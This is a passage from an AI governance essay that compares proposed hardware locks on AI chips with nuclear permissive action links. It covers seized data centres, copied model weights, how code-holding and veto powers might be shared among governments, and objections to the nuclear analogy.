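A shared flaw could also put countries that obey the agreement at a disadvantage. Aarne and Petrie consider two rival powers whose chips enforce the same rules. If one power secretly learns to bypass the rules, it can pull ahead while the other is still trying to unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could respond to a violation by immediately leaving the agreement. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they did not find very plausible in 2025.

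This is a good argument against relying on locks between two powers with many chips of their own. It is weaker when a smaller country hosts chips for others, who would usually have plenty of computing power elsewhere. The United States did not have this problem with its nuclear locks because it held every code and could unlock its weapons whenever it chose.

### Time, spare parts and copied models

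A bomb can be used only once, but a seized cluster can do useful work every day it runs. Retaking the cluster after a week is still worthwhile because it prevents all later work. While the chips are running, however, the captor gains from every day of negotiation. In a standoff over locked bombs, the owner loses little by negotiating as long as the locks hold.

A seized site would slowly decline without spare parts and software from the chips' makers, as the nuclear warheads in Ukraine would have done without Russian maintenance. But a single large training run could finish long before that decline mattered.

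A lock on the chips cannot prevent the use of stolen model weights because, unlike a stolen bomb, the weights can be copied any number of times and run on other chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. Detection is little help once the host has expelled the inspectors, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes.

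A captor needs only one copy of a model, so the 9% figure does not measure how safe the models at the site are. If a model would be dangerous in the host's hands, its owner would do better to keep it out of the host country. The host would then have to use the model remotely or do without it, which makes hosting less attractive.

### Who should hold the codes

A lock on chips poses a much greater risk to an innocent host than a lock on bombs. Although the United States kept all the codes for its bombs, a host lost nothing in peacetime while they stayed locked. But if a code-holder stops renewing a data centre's licences, hospitals and companies that depend on it might have to stop work within days.

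Rival powers would probably not let one government hold the codes for chips everywhere. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead (described in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

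*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes that a central authority issue the licences. This looks fairer, though the paper identifies forged licences as a key risk.

Several governments could share the power to sign. Suppose that five do, and that one of them hosts the site. The host's own signature should not count there, because it would use it after a seizure. That leaves four governments:

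| Signatures needed from the other four | Accomplices a seizing host needs | Refusals needed to switch off an innocent host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to five, so any extra protection against seizure reduces protection against abuse by the same amount. Requiring two signatures seems reasonable if the host has no close allies among the four. If two of the four are close allies, they could provide both signatures and keep a seized site running.

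Requiring a code from the host country as well, as in the three-party lock that American officials discussed in 1961, would change little, because a country that hosts a data centre can already veto its use by cutting the power.

The code-holders might also be dishonest. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that has found a way around the locks on its own chips and then refuses to approve updates for everyone else's, so that its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would require all the major governments to approve new rules but let a majority, or even one government, extend the existing ones. This protects innocent hosts well, but if the same rule applied to a seized site, one government friendly to the seizer might be able to keep it running.

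They also suggest that governments could limit the veto to chips used for AI research and development, while chips that provide everyday services would fall back on basic permissions. A wrongful refusal would then do much less harm.

People disagree about whether vetoes are desirable. Aarne and Petrie think vetoes could help countries that are behind in AI persuade the leading countries to slow down or share their technology. Sastry and colleagues, in their survey of compute governance, warn that a veto could give enormous power to everyone who holds one, and that giving many parties a veto has blocked useful progress in other fields. They add that veto-holders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, which could expose commercial secrets. These objections are strongest when governments must approve each piece of work, and weaker for a simple licence that governments renew unless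 someone has seized the site.

The draft treaty offers a possible compromise. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten certain limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it. Governments could similarly suspend a host's licences for a few days if they suspected a seizure, then restore them unless most of the group confirmed it. This would prevent one official's mistake from keeping an innocent host shut down, but a host that had seized the chips would also get its licences back if the governments could not agree.

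Every party also has to trust the lock itself, whoever holds the codes. The United States could keep its nuclear locks secret because it designed them and owned the weapons. Rival governments would want to inspect a chip lock for hidden weaknesses, and what they learned could help them defeat it. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing complex technology took close technical work and a great deal of trust, a lesson Ding applies to "Permissive Action Links for AI".

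Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival groups of countries could design the locks together, or each supply a separate layer. One group's enclosure could sit inside another's, so neither would have to trust the other's work completely. This would cost more, but a flaw in one layer would not by itself open the chip.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some critics oppose modeling AI policy on nuclear controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they do plutonium or enriched uranium, and that computing power is only the closest equivalent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls AI and nuclear weapons more different than alike, but notes that both require finite physical inputs.

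Locking a seized site would achieve little if the host could get enough computing power elsewhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models were far smaller than the leading ones, but if such methods become able to train leading models, a lock on one large site will be less useful. Locks on bombs don't have this weakness, because better communications would not help anyone make a bomb out of scattered plutonium.

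Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the main objections to doing so. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply useful concepts and warnings, and that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

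This is a good reason to study the nuclear cases, but the success of nuclear locks does not show that chip locks would work. The nuclear evidence is also limited, since no host is known to have tried to break the lock on a seized American bomb. The critics are right that AI's civilian uses matter, because those uses are the main reason a wrongly locked chip does much more harm than a wrongly locked bomb in peacetime.

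*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Its proposals include ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets. This answers some doubts about whether countries could verify an agreement, but inspectors can do little once a host has openly expelled them.

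At least one difference between bombs and chips strengthens the case for locks on chips. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards have some chance of detecting a stolen weapon. Chips give off no such signal, and a host that feared an attack on a seized data centre could move them to other buildings. Other countries might never find them all, but a lock built into each chip would move with it.
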